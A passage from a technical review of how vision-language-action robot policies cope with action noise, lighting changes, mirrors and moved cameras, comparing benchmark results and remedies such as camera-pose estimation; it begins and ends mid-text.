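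Visual faults also come in steady and fluctuating forms. A camera knocked sideways can produce a similar error in every frame, and so act like an offset. Errors from pixel noise that varies between frames should partly cancel out. A small but constant error in the mug's estimated position may therefore be worse than a larger one that changes from frame to frame.

Some of the figures conflict. Guo and colleagues list a success rate of 31.4% under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is much stronger than the noise at which π0 supposedly never succeeds. One of the printed noise strengths is probably wrong, so the exact thresholds may be unreliable.

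Guo and colleagues attribute π0's sensitivity to the quadratic accumulation described above and to the lack of recoveries in the demonstrations. On a real arm, they saw large oscillations, missed grasps and occasionally an overturned bowl. They also conclude that actions are the most fragile part of a VLA policy, because the same percentage of noise does less harm when added to images. That comparison is unreliable because a 5% change in a pixel's brightness is hard to see, while an arm's movements during fine work may not be much larger than 5% of its range.

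Training a policy to tolerate action errors does not necessarily help it cope with bad images. Guo and colleagues trained one version of π0 against action noise alone. Its success rate with dead pixels rose from 20.8% to 40.8%, which they present as evidence that one kind of robustness helps with another. But its average over all six of their image perturbations went from 62.6% to 62.0%, as it did worse with colour changes and with rotated or shifted images. The average should have risen if image faults did damage only by causing small action errors, but tolerating small errors doesn't help much if the policy is heading for the wrong place.

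### What policies rely on in the image

How much a changed image alters the robot's movement depends on which information the policy uses from it. Fei and colleagues split the layout tasks of LIBERO-Plus into those that add distracting objects and those that move the target object. Adding objects hardly affected π0, π0-FAST and several other policies, but moving the target lowered their success rates significantly. The policies had apparently learned the target's usual position more than its appearance.

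Results from a harsher benchmark, *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), support the same conclusion. Policies that score above 90% on ordinary LIBERO fell to 0.0% on altered versions of the tasks, which the paper attributes to memorised movements and layouts. However, the benchmark's main position test makes a large change to the scene. Two to four objects swap places, according to *RageVLA* (2026), so a gripper that goes to the mug's old position finds something else there. A milder test moves only the object to be picked up, by 0.1 to 0.5 of an undefined unit. OpenVLA and π0 fail beyond 0.2, and π0.5 beyond 0.4.

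According to *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026), LIBERO-Plus shifts the target and adds distractors but doesn't swap objects. π0 completes 68.9% of those tasks. It seems to cope with modest displacements but fail with large ones.

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) looked for the memorised movements inside the networks. They recorded π0.5's internal activations during one task, then pasted them into its action module while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. The arm followed the recorded task's path 99.6% of the time. They conclude that the policy stores movements tied to fixed coordinates in the workspace.

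The 99.6% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because Grant and colleagues overwrote the last two of the action module's 18 layers at every action position and time step. The current image could barely affect the output, so the arm could hardly do anything but repeat the recording. The figure was also much lower for other policies, at 52.1% for the smaller SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5.

Their test on a real arm is more informative. They moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. With the pasted activations, the arm went to the old coordinates in all 50 trials, even when there was nothing there to grasp. Without them, it went to the object's new position. The late layers seem to encode a target location rather than an object to look for, but the intact policy computed that location from the current image.

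### Ignored instructions

Policies also repeat memorised movements when the instruction changes. Fei and colleagues replaced the target in both the instruction and the goal with another object in the same scene. Success dropped to nearly zero, and in almost every rollout they examined, the robot carried out the original task, such as picking up the alphabet soup when asked for the butter.

Fei and colleagues also deleted the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the tasks that vary the object, and they report a significant drop only on the long tasks. But Grant and colleagues found that it fell from 98% to 12% on the tasks that vary the goal. The 12% figure is easier to believe, since the scene in those tasks doesn't reveal what the robot is supposed to do.

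Grant and colleagues could read the type of instruction from the late layers of every language-capable policy they tested, with over 99% accuracy, so it is too strong to say that VLA policies ignore language. Most of the policies relied little on the instruction when the scene already identified the task. Without an instruction on the object tasks, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 96.0% of the time, but π0.5 dropped to 31.6% and SmolVLA to zero.

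Wulff and Cangelosi similarly found that the actions predicted by π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 changed little when the instruction used synonyms or named objects that weren't in the scene, but changed a lot when the instruction was empty or gave the opposite direction. They measured predicted actions on recorded data without running the robot, so their results don't include accumulated errors.

### Robustness and insensitivity

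A memorised movement can make a policy look robust to bad images. A policy that recognises the kitchen scene from a few coarse colours and then plays back the demonstrated reach would still succeed with a blurred camera, a repainted wall or dimmed lamps, because the mug is where it always was. A policy that actually locates the mug could do worse on the same test, since blur makes the mug harder to locate, and the benchmark would then rank it below the memorising policy.

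A robust policy responds to changes that matter, such as the mug's position, and ignores those that don't, such as the wallpaper. An insensitive policy ignores both, so it also passes any test that changes the wallpaper but leaves the mug in place. Most of the lighting, background and image-quality tests in LIBERO-Plus are of this type.

π0's scores are at least compatible with some playback. It completes 79.0% of the LIBERO-Plus tasks with degraded images and 81.4% of those with new backgrounds, yet it almost always fails when the arm starts from a different pose, which would throw off a memorised movement. But the unfamiliar joint angles could also confuse π0 without any memorised path. It can't be ignoring its cameras either. When Fei and colleagues blacked out all of them, success collapsed to nearly zero across the policies they tested.

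Training on altered images can make the ambiguity worse. Fei and colleagues built their training set by replaying the actions from recorded demonstrations in scenes with new lighting, backgrounds, camera positions and other changes, and keeping the runs that succeeded. They left out displaced targets because the automatically generated movements were unreliable. The training set therefore contained thousands of changed images, but hardly any that required a changed movement. After this training, OpenVLA-OFT's score with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, while its score with new starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The first gain may reflect a better ability to locate objects, or a stronger tendency to make the same movement whatever the camera shows.

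Blurring the image and moving the mug in the same test would separate the two explanations. If the policy still reaches the mug, it is getting the mug's position from the blurred image. If it succeeds with blur only when the mug is in its usual place, its high score comes from the fixed layout.

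## Changes in lighting, exposure and background

A change of light can give almost every pixel in the image a different value, even though nothing on the table has moved.

### From light to pixel values

Light adds up. If *I*₁ is the image of a table under the ceiling lamp alone and *I*₂ the image under a desk lamp alone, the image under both lamps is

*I* = *I*₁ + *I*₂

and halving the output of one lamp halves its term. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLight*, used this rule to make training data. They put a robot in a curtained box with eight programmable lamps and replayed each movement under different lights, which gave 2,800 recordings. By blending pairs of recordings they produced another 196,000 without moving the robot again.

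The rule holds only for the sensor's raw values. Cameras normally apply gamma encoding before they output an image, compressing these values by raising them to a power of roughly 1/2.2. With half the light, a grey value of 160 out of 255 falls to about 117, and with a tenth of the light it falls to about 56.

Coloured light scales the red, green and blue channels by different amounts. Under a pure red lamp, a red cube and a white cube both look red and a blue cube looks almost black. A lamp to one side casts shadows, and a shadow's edge can resemble the edge of an object. Jin and colleagues designed one of their tasks around this problem. The robot has to hang a doughnut-shaped object on a small stand, and misreading shadows can lead to a poor grasp point. Shiny surfaces add highlights, and where a highlight exceeds the sensor's maximum, the pixel is plain white and later processing cannot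 recover the detail.

Most cameras automatically compensate for part of a change in lighting. Automatic exposure lengthens the time the sensor collects light, gain amplifies the signal, and white balance rescales the colour channels so that grey objects appear grey. But longer exposures blur moving objects, and gain also amplifies noise. A gripper moving at 20 centimetres per second travels 6.7 millimetres during an exposure of 1/30 of a second, which smears it over one or two of OpenVLA's pixels if the picture spans a metre of table.

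A camera's automatic exposure and white balance usually adjust the whole image. They can largely correct an even dimming or tint, but not a shadow across half the table. A bright lamp in view can make the camera shorten its exposure, which darkens the rest of the scene.

### Scores in LIBERO-Plus

LIBERO-Plus varies the colour of the diffuse light, the direction of the lamp, the strength of highlights, and whether the arm and objects cast shadows. The simulator has no automatic exposure, so the policy receives the full change in lighting. A real sensor would also produce noisier images in a dimmer scene, but the simulator does not.

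In the first analysis by Fei and colleagues, changed lighting cut OpenVLA's success rate from 76.5% to 4.4%, while OpenVLA-OFT's fell from 97.1% to 85.8%. OpenVLA-OFT has a wrist camera, whose close-up view changes less with the light. A version without that camera fell from 95.3% to 68.2%. OpenVLA also has only the third-person view but did far worse, so the wrist camera can't fully explain the difference between the two models.

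One kind of background change gives the room a new theme, such as brick instead of painted walls, from a collection of 950 textures. The other gives the table or floor a new surface. Neither had much effect on OpenVLA-OFT, which scored 92.4%, but OpenVLA dropped to 25.3%. WorldVLA, a policy that also learns to predict images, did worst, falling from 79.1% to 14.5%.

Many policies from 2026 have almost solved both factors. The table gives success rates in percent on the final benchmark and includes results with moved cameras for comparison. Ma and colleagues measured ABot-M0, while *PLaW-VLA* and *Leap-VLA* report the figures for the policies of the same names.

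| Policy | Changed light | Changed background | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 8.1 | 34.8 | 0.8 |
| π0 | 85.0 | 81.4 | 13.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 88.7 | 93.3 | 56.4 |
| PLaW-VLA | 93.1 | 93.6 | 41.5 |
| ABot-M0 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 65.7 |
| Leap-VLA | 53.5 | 55.6 | 77.2 |

ABot-M0 completes 96.8% of the unaltered LIBERO tasks, about 2 points more than under new lighting. *NF-VLA* (2026) reports a policy that scores 96.9% under changed light but only 72.6% in total. *ZimaBlue* (2026), fine-tuned only on standard demonstrations, has the highest light and background scores in its own comparison and a total of 86.7%. *StellaVLA* (2026), with an average of 85.1%, describes both factors as close to saturation. The policy in *ΔWAM* scores 94.1% on backgrounds and still ranks behind two of its rivals.

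*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changes only the action head and scores 98.3% under altered lighting, the highest among these papers. The new head first predicts a rotated coordinate frame suited to the current movement, then builds the action in that frame from a small set of shared patterns. The policy averages 97.7% on unaltered LIBERO, so the lighting changes did it no measurable harm. It also scored 93.3% with new backgrounds. If the new head accounts for the gain, much of the damage from changed light occurs where the network converts features into movements, and a better vision encoder isn't the only way to reduce it.

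Leap-VLA is the exception. Its developers think it locates things by geometry and motion but has overfitted to the brightness and colours of its training images.

### A dark room with bright images

*Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance* (Cowling, November 2026) illustrates how much a camera can mask a change in lighting from a policy. Cowling trained four policies on the same 50 demonstrations to control a real, low-cost robot arm, which had to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. π0.5 and SmolVLA are VLA policies, while ACT and Diffusion Policy are smaller networks without a pretrained language model.

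Each policy made ten attempts at about 520 lux, close to the level during the demonstrations. The next day, each made ten more at about 45 lux, with the lamps off and the windows partly covered. Lux measures the light falling on a surface. The ball was placed in the same positions on both days.

The robot succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts in normal light and 19 of 40 in low light, and no policy's total changed by more than one success. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the change in overall success rate runs from a loss of 23 percentage points to a gain of 19. Cowling puts the probability of a loss of 20 points or more at 2.4%, but a loss of 10 points remains possible.

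The recorded images explain the result better than the policies do. Light at the front camera fell by a factor of 10.7, which at a fixed exposure would have lowered the average grey value from 161 to about 55 after gamma encoding. It fell only to 156. The wrist camera's average fell further, from 162 to 130. Both cameras had automatic exposure and white balance switched on, which probably compensated for most of the dimming, but Cowling read the settings only afterwards and ran no comparison with the exposure locked.

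The side effects were small too. The wrist images lost sharpness, but no more than the dimming alone would cause, so there was no sign of added motion blur. The share of repeated frames on the front camera rose only from 10% to 13%. The effect on noise is unknown because the saved videos were compressed, which removes grain that the policies saw.

The normal-light session matched the demonstrations in lux, but its front-camera images were warmer and 47% more saturated than the training images. Images from the dark room were closer to the training images in colour. A lux meter doesn't measure the colour or direction of the light, which affect the image, as do the camera's settings.

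The experiment provides little evidence of how the four policies would handle dark images, since none of them received any. Cowling recommends logging the camera settings and comparing brightness and colour with the training images. To measure a policy's own robustness, the tester should lock the exposure. Correcting a wrong setting between recording and testing is a bad idea, because the correction is itself a distribution shift. In this study, the front camera's flicker filter was set for 60 Hz mains in a country that uses 50 Hz, and it was right to leave the setting unchanged.

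Cowling accidentally ran one block of ten low-light attempts twice, which gives a sense of how noisy such tests are. Diffusion Policy succeeded seven times in each block, but the outcomes matched at only six of the ten ball positions, about as many as chance would produce.

Cowling suggests that automatic exposure may be one reason why lighting changes seem to do more harm in some simulators than on a real bench. But the low light in this study was fairly even, and the test included no hard shadows, glare or flicker. *RoboAug* (2026) reports tests on two real robots under 20 unfamiliar lighting conditions. The comparison method suffered most from large shifts in colour temperature, strong shadows, and moving light with high contrast. Automatic exposure corrects the whole picture, so it can't remove shadows or local contrast. On one task, opening a pot of corn, the comparison method succeeded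 30% of the time and the paper's own method 75%, even though the paper's method had trained with altered backgrounds and no altered lighting.

Testing at two light levels also can't show where a policy starts to fail. The protocol in *RoHIL* (2026) is better suited to that because it increases the lighting shift in steps of 10% while a real arm does precise jobs such as plugging in a memory module.

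### Robust to light, blind to colour

Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) found in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* that randomly recolouring a policy's training images to prepare it for unusual lighting can work for the wrong reason.

One study first added a coloured spotlight to simulated LIBERO scenes. On the tasks that vary the object, SmolVLA succeeded in 89.4% of rollouts without the spotlight and 7.8% with randomly chosen spotlight settings. When a search program chose the most damaging settings, success fell to zero. Unlike the optimised light, the random one isn't an attack, yet it reduced success far more than the changes in LIBERO-Plus do for most policies. A score above 90% on LIBERO-Plus therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy will cope with a strong coloured spotlight.

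Watanabe and colleagues then trained a second version of SmolVLA on images with random changes to hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. It scored 93.2% under the optimised spotlight, but the training had also taught it to do without colour. When they converted the camera images to greyscale, it still scored 90.5%, against 10.0% for the original.

That does not lower performance on LIBERO, where the robot seldom has to tell apart two objects that differ only in colour. It does matter in a task such as "pick up the red ball" with a blue ball of the same size beside it. On a real arm under ordinary light, the original SmolVLA did this correctly in 78.8% of 80 trials and the recoloured version in 48.8%. In about 37 of its 41 failures, the recoloured version grasped the wrong ball. It grasped the right one 39 times, so its choice between the two balls was no better than chance.

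Their remedy is to keep the hue fixed and vary everything else. SmolVLA trained this way succeeded in 95.0% of trials under ordinary light and 88.8% under the spotlight. On a harder choice between red and pink, it succeeded in 82.5% of trials in ordinary light, compared with 50.0% for the version trained with random hues.

Preserving hue during fine-tuning did not solve the problem for π0.5. Under ordinary light, it scored 47.5% with no recolouring, 40.0% with random hues, and 51.3% with the hue preserved. In that last condition, every failure was a ball of the wrong colour, so π0.5 was grasping reliably but choosing the ball at random. Watanabe and colleagues suspect its pretraining is the cause. Whatever the reason, the policy never had a sensitivity to colour for the fine-tuning to protect.

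Automatic exposure and white balance were on during all the real-robot trials, as in Cowling's study, but here they did not prevent the policy from failing. On a simpler task with a single red ball, the spotlight reduced the original SmolVLA's success rate from 67.5% to zero (0 of 40 trials).

Because LIBERO-Plus builds on the same LIBERO tasks, its scores under lighting changes don't show whether a policy sees colour correctly in unusual light or ignores colour altogether. Testing the policy on greyscale images, or with two objects that differ only in colour, would be an easy way to find out.

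### Colours and textures in a second simulator

*Colosseum V2*, by Morgan and colleagues, reports averages over all 11 visual perturbations, which include a moved camera as well as coloured light and new textures. ACT lost about 29 points whether it used one arm or two. π0.5 lost 7.7 points with one arm and 9.9 with two, but its baseline was low, so it also had fewer points to lose.

They attribute the difference to pretraining and to the size of the vision encoder. π0.5's encoder has about 400 million parameters and was pretrained on a huge collection of web images, whereas ACT's has about 11 million. This explanation fits the LIBERO-Plus results for recent policies but doesn't explain why OpenVLA, which has large pretrained encoders, still did very badly under changed light.

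Four of the seven conditions in their real-robot check changed the colour of the light, table, background or object, so the rough agreement they found between simulator and hardware covers these factors.

### Mirrors

Unlike a change from a painted wall to a brick one, a mirror can add what looks like a second mug where there is nothing to grasp. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added mirrors to eight simulated tasks and tested five policies with one upright mirror, two upright mirrors at right angles, and a mirrored tabletop. The table gives success rates in percent.

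| Policy | No mirror | One mirror | Two mirrors | Mirrored tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS | 67.5 | 21.7 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| VPP2 | 72.5 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 27.5 |
| Awomo-0.5 | 60.8 | 15.8 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Rex-M1 Preview | 66.7 | 15.8 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0 | 62.5 | 52.5 | 47.5 |

An upright mirror is also an obstacle, so Liu and colleagues repeated the upright tests for two policies with non-reflective panels of the same shape. They conclude that collisions alone don't explain the failures. Their counts also imply that reflections alone explain less than a reader would infer from the table. With one mirror, WALL-OSS failed nine rollouts that it completed with the plain panel, and completed four that it failed with the panel. Its success rate must therefore have been only 5/120, or about 4 points, higher with the panel than with the mirror. About 42 of the 46 points it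 lost with the mirror were also lost with the panel.

Reflections matter more with two mirrors. By the same calculation, they account for 19 of the 52.5 points WALL-OSS lost and 32.5 of the 54 Awomo-0.5 lost. At least half of the failures that occurred only with mirrors happened without the robot touching a mirror or panel. But a large, unfamiliar panel near the table is a serious problem even without reflections, whether because it blocks the arm or changes the scene.

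The mirrored tabletop does not physically obstruct the arm, but it produced the clearest evidence of confusion. On three grasping tasks, VPP2's success rate fell from 97.8% to 4.4%. In 95.6% of rollouts, it closed the gripper where there was no object and lifted the empty gripper, which it never did on the ordinary table. No test used an equally unfamiliar but non-reflective tabletop, so some of the drop could come from the surface being unfamiliar rather than from its reflections.

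In another test, a T-shaped block stood against an upright mirror, so the block and its reflection formed a single outline. The robot had to push the real block away. With one such outline, VPP2 hit the mirror about 12 times per attempt and moved the block less than a hundredth of a millimetre.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model, separated the block from its reflection in all 15 attempts. It controls the arm by calling motion tools and looks again between calls. It scored 65% on the mirror-free tasks, far above the 5.5% that the best general-purpose model reached in Anthropic's kitchen study, though Liu and colleagues chose tasks on which existing policies do well. Its score fell by only 10.8 points on average across the mirror conditions, even though it touched the mirrors more often than any other policy. Looking again after a failed movement may help it, but the policies ran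 with different time and computing budgets, so the comparison isn't fair.

None of the three policies tested could reliably complete the task when a panel hid the blocks and cups from the main camera and left only their reflections in a mirror visible. WALL-OSS and Awomo-0.5 never completed it. GPT-6 Astra reached the real cups every time but finished at most one attempt in five. Mentioning the mirror in the instruction did not consistently improve results.

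The losses also occur on real robots. On four tasks with a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in 77.5% of trials without a mirror, 52.5% with an upright mirror and 27.5% on a mirrored tabletop. FastWAM, a policy that also learns to predict video, succeeded in 60%, 30% and 10% of trials under the same conditions. Each policy stacked blocks in eight of ten trials on the ordinary table and in none on the mirrored one.

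## Cameras that have been moved or turned

A robot arm moves in coordinates measured from its own base, whereas a camera records where things are relative to itself. Converting one into the other requires the camera extrinsics, which are the camera's position and orientation relative to the robot. If *p* is the mug's position in the camera's coordinates, its position in the robot's coordinates is

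*q* = *Rp* + *τ*

where the rotation matrix *R* describes which way the camera points and the vector *τ* where it stands.

VLA policies normally receive neither *R* nor *τ*. If the camera never moved during the demonstrations, both were constant, so any link the policy learned between image position and arm movement holds only for that camera position and orientation. Moving the camera can therefore change the predicted actions even when nothing on the table has changed, as *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) notes.

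If a camera turns sideways by only 5 degrees, a point one metre away appears to shift by about 9 centimetres (tan 5° × 1 metre). That is more than the width of most mugs and more than twice the width of a banana, so the gripper would miss the object. In a 224-pixel picture spanning one metre of table, the shift is about 20 pixels, and a person glancing at the picture would probably notice nothing wrong.

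If the camera instead moves 15 degrees around the mug and keeps pointing at it, the mug stays in the middle of the picture, but "left" in the picture is now a different direction for the robot. A 20-centimetre reach in the old direction ends about 5 centimetres off target. The picture also shows different sides of the objects and the gripper.

Feedback can correct some of this error. A turned camera shifts the gripper and the mug by about the same amount in the image, so a policy that compares their positions there still gets the gap between them roughly right. But if the policy takes the gripper's position from the joint readings and the mug's from the image, new images don't correct the 9-centimetre error. The use of joint readings can't be the whole explanation, because OpenVLA has no joint readings and still fails almost every task with a moved camera.

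### Scores with a moved camera

In LIBERO-Plus, the third-person camera moves back, turns in place, or travels along a sphere around the scene, within cones of 15 to 75 degrees. At the maximum distance, twice the original, a mug covers a quarter as many pixels. In the first analysis by Fei and colleagues, π0's score fell from 94.2% to 15.8%, UniVLA's from 95.2% to 4.3%, and WorldVLA's from 79.1% to 0.3%. Each of the lower scores averages over all three kinds of movement, so it doesn't separate the effect of a slight turn from that of a large move around the scene.

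π0 scored 61.0% in the later rerun, which shows that the size of the drop depends on the trained version. But π0 also did badly in another simulator, RLBench. In *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained it there from a single viewpoint, and its success rate fell from about 65.3% to 6.3% when they swung the camera 15 degrees around.

*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the conversion to robot coordinates is at fault. Its policy, w²VLA, is designed to separate where an object is from what to do with it. The policy represents location as a heatmap over the image patches that marks the object named in the instruction. A small network turns the heatmap into numbers that steer the movement.

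w²VLA, trained on all 40 LIBERO tasks, completes 88.6% of them when they are unaltered. On LIBERO-Plus, its success rate falls by less than 2 percentage points when the lighting, background or image quality changes, but it drops to 9.8% when the camera is moved. In these tests, the heatmap marking the target object came from the simulator's record of each object's outline, because some LIBERO objects don't look like what their names suggest. The policy therefore didn't have to find the object in the image, yet it still reached for the wrong place. Tsagkas and colleagues conclude that it had learned a link from heatmap position to gripper movement that holds only for the camera position and angle used in training.

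OTTER, a similarly sized policy without such a heatmap, lost only about 28 points when the cameras were moved. A precise position in the image seems to be a disadvantage if the network has learned only one way to convert it. Tsagkas and colleagues suggest using depth and camera calibration to place the heatmap in the robot's 3D coordinates.

Large-scale robot training helps with moved cameras but doesn't solve the problem. In *ΔWAM*'s comparison, Cosmos Policy, which builds on a video model, and π0.5 score highest with moved cameras, at 75.8% and 75.4%. *ΔWAM*'s own policy scores 60.9%, although it handles degraded images and new starting poses better than any other policy listed. X-VLA completes 89.7% of the tasks with a new starting pose but only 23.4% of those with a moved camera, so a policy can handle unfamiliar arm positions well and still fail often with unfamiliar viewpoints.

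On the two-armed tasks of RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, *ΔWAM*'s policy falls from 92.2% to 19.1% when the camera moves. Of the six policies with published camera scores, π0.5 does best, at 45.6%.

Policies on real arms fail in the same way. *Learning to Move Before Learning to Do* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, ICML 2026) tested three policies on a small WidowX arm, with two tasks: putting a carrot on a plate and pushing a pumpkin to the left. With the camera in place, NORA, which had learned from about a million demonstrations before fine-tuning, succeeded in 65% of the carrot trials and 85% of the pumpkin trials. After a large camera shift, it failed every trial and often grasped at empty space. A policy trained only on the 200 demonstrations for each task also failed every trial after the shift.

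Shi and colleagues' own policy reached 15% and 25%. Before training on demonstrations, the robot moved around at random for 30 hours, pushing and toppling things, and the network learned to infer which action led from one image to the next. This should make the network attend to the gripper and the objects it touches rather than the background. The policy still depends on the camera's viewpoint, because the same change in the image corresponds to a different arm movement when the viewpoint changes.

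The trials, more than 600 in all, average about 20 for each combination of policy, task and condition, so a 15% success rate is roughly three successes. A difference of three successes to none could easily be chance, but eight to none over both tasks probably isn't, though the robot still failed four times out of five.

### Actions in a learned frame

Some remedies change the coordinates in which the policy expresses its actions. Yang and colleagues designed their action head, which also did well under changed lighting, mainly for geometric changes. Pulling open a drawer is the same movement whichever way the drawer faces, but in fixed coordinates it looks like a different action for each direction.

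The head builds each movement from shared patterns in a rotated frame. A small network predicts the rotation *R* from the policy's internal features, and the head uses it to convert the result to fixed coordinates:

Δ*x* = *R* (*w*₁*B*₁*z* + *w*₂*B*₂*z* + …)

The matrices *B* are the patterns, and all tasks share them. At each step, the network outputs the weights *w*, which add up to 1, and the vector *z*, which sets the size and mix of the movement. A second set of patterns produces the gripper's rotation. Training compares only the final movement with the demonstrator's, so nobody has to label the frames. Two extra penalties keep the patterns distinct and stop the frame from jumping between steps.

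The resulting policy, MCF-Proto, scores 69.7% with moved cameras, compared with 66.4% for π0-FAST, the next best in the paper's table. The comparison scores come from the first LIBERO-Plus analysis, so the table lacks newer policies such as π0.5.

It's unclear how much of this score comes from the frame, because Yang and colleagues tested the head with parts removed on the unaltered tasks only. There, a plain head scored 93.8%, the frame alone 94.7%, the patterns alone 94.4%, and the full version 97.7%. They also measured the angle between the demonstrated movement and the nearest axis of the predicted frame. With the frame alone, it was about 33 to 36 degrees, no better than the roughly 32 degrees a randomly turned frame would average. Adding the patterns reduced it to 11 to 19 degrees, so the two parts seem to depend on each other.

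The learned frame also differs from the camera's frame. The network infers the learned frame from image features, which change when the camera moves, and nothing in training specifies where the camera is.

### Known and estimated camera positions

A more direct remedy is to give the policy the extrinsics. Li, Jiang and colleagues describe several ways of doing so. In *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?* (2025), Jiang, Ji and colleagues add information about the line of sight, or ray, through each part of the image. For a pixel at (*u*, *v*), the ray starts at the camera's position *τ* and runs in the direction

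*r* = *R* *K*⁻¹ (*u*, *v*, 1)ᵀ

where the matrix *K* contains the camera's focal length and image centre. If two cameras both show the mug in the middle of the picture, the pixels may look alike, but the rays differ. The network still has to work out how far along the ray the mug is.

Another method, OC-VLA, trains the policy to output movements in the camera's coordinates, and software converts them using the known extrinsics. A third, 4D-VLA, projects the pixels into the robot's coordinates before the policy processes them.

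*Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) supports this approach, arguing that it makes a new camera pose a new measurement of the same scene instead of a new task. It proposes recording each demonstration with several calibrated cameras and including tasks that no single view can solve, which would force the network to use the poses. A robot could then move a camera on purpose, for example to see a mug's hidden handle before grasping it. The paper gives no test results for these proposals.

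The weakness is that the extrinsics must be correct. If someone knocks the tripod after calibration, the policy receives the old pose with the new picture, and the 9-centimetre error returns. Li, Jiang and colleagues therefore built CamVLA, which extends an existing policy to estimate the camera's pose from the image.

CamVLA has two outputs. The action head predicts the movement Δ*p* in the camera's coordinates, where a movement to the left in the picture is always a movement to the left. A small extra network estimates *R* and *τ* from the averaged image features. Software then converts the movement for the robot. For a movement from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the conversion is

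Δ*q* = (*Rp*₂ + *τ*) − (*Rp*₁ + *τ*) = *R*Δ*p*

The camera's position *τ* cancels out, so only an error in the estimated direction affects the movement. The extra network adds 6.3 million parameters to π0's 3.2 billion and adds about one millisecond to each prediction. It needs calibrated cameras only during training, when it learns from their true poses.

In simulation, Li, Jiang and colleagues trained policies on 13 viewpoints spaced 15 degrees apart in a half circle around the robot and tested them on 24 viewpoints in between. Across six tasks, π0 succeeded in an average of 33.2% of rollouts without CamVLA and 51.4% with it. GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 28.4% without CamVLA and 38.4% with it.

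This gain was almost as large at the training viewpoints, where π0 averaged 36.5% and CamVLA 54.4%, so most of it does not come from coping better with new viewpoints. Camera coordinates seem to make it easier to learn from many viewpoints at once, because the same motion in the image no longer corresponds to a different action for each camera.

Using the camera's true extrinsics instead of estimated ones raised the score only from 51.4% to 52.3%. When the training viewpoints were 45 degrees apart, the score fell to 26.3% even with the true extrinsics, compared with 21.2% with estimates and 16.8% for plain π0. The missing extrinsics are therefore only part of the problem. The image features also differ from an unfamiliar angle, and a correct conversion can't repair a movement that was already wrong in camera coordinates.

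Tests on a real Franka arm gave similar results. The policies were trained on five viewpoints, then tested on five household tasks, such as wiping a table. During the tests, the camera was either at a training position or 5, 10 or 15 degrees further around the robot. Each percentage in the table is based on 300 trials.

| Policy | Training position | 5° | 10° | 15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 39.3 | 16.0 |
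| π0 with CamVLA | 79.0 | 68.0 | 55.3 | 29.3 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 64.7 | 52.0 | 35.7 | 14.7 |
| GR00T N1.7 with CamVLA | 80.7 | 72.3 | 53.0 | 33.0 |

At the training camera position, CamVLA's success rate is about 16 points higher than π0's. Relative to that position, π0 keeps 84% of its successes when the camera is moved by 5 degrees and 25% at 15 degrees, while the CamVLA version keeps 86% and 37%. CamVLA is therefore modestly more robust, but most attempts still fail at 15 degrees. Li, Jiang and colleagues left out wrist cameras so that none of these policies could rely on an unaffected view.

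The pose estimates were poor at the moved positions. After a move of 5 degrees, the estimated direction was off by 4.7 degrees on average, almost as much as the move itself, and after 15 degrees it was off by 9.4. Errors of this size do little harm over a short step. If a policy covers a fifth of the remaining distance to the mug at each step, 80% of the distance remains after one step with perfect aim, and 80.3% with aim that is 9.4 degrees off. A wrong direction does more harm in a long chunk, and CamVLA executed two seconds of motion between predictions on the real arm.

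A wrong direction alone probably wouldn't have cut π0 to 16%. By the same arithmetic, a 15-degree error would leave 81% of the distance to the mug after each step, so a policy that otherwise read the image correctly would still reach it. Misjudged positions and unfamiliar features probably caused most of the drop.

### Rendering the training view

If the policy works only from the training viewpoint, software can try to reconstruct that viewpoint from the new picture. According to Li, Jiang and colleagues, AnyCamVLA (Heo, Woo and colleagues, 2026) does this using the poses of both the old and the new camera. The policy doesn't have to change.

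For a camera that has only turned, the reconstruction is simple. Each pixel moves to a new place given by

*x*′ ∼ *K* *R* *K*⁻¹ *x*

where *x* is the old pixel position with a 1 appended, *R* is now the rotation between the two views, and the symbol ∼ means "equal after rescaling so that the last number is 1". The formula contains no distances, so it works for near and far objects alike. The only loss is at the edge. If the picture spans one metre of table at a distance of one metre, a turn of 5 degrees leaves about a tenth of the training view outside the new one.

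If the camera has moved sideways, near objects shift more than far ones, so the software needs the depth of every pixel. It places each pixel in 3D space, projects the points into the training camera's view, and fills the gaps. Errors in depth move objects in the reconstructed view. If the two viewpoints are 30 degrees apart, a 2-centimetre error in a mug's depth moves it 1 centimetre to the side. The software also has to generate surfaces that the new camera can't see, and a plausible but wrong mug handle could be worse for a grasp than a missing one. Like the methods that feed the extrinsics to the policy, this one fails if the stated camera pose is out of date.

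### Correcting the features with one demonstration

In December 2025, Li, Zhang and colleagues proposed in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* that a change of viewpoint leaves the policy's ability to act intact and that only the image features need correcting. They tested this on π0.5 by freezing the whole network and training a very small correction on one new demonstration per task from the moved camera.

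The smaller of their two corrections, Feature Token Modulation (FTM), rescales and shifts the features after the vision encoder:

*F*′ = (1 + *γ*) ⊙ *F* + *β*

*F* contains a vector of 2,048 numbers for each image patch, and ⊙ multiplies each number by its own factor. The vectors *γ* and *β* are the same for every patch and every image, so there are only 4,096 numbers to train.

Feature Linear Adaptation (FLA) goes into the vision encoder and changes its weight matrices:

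*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

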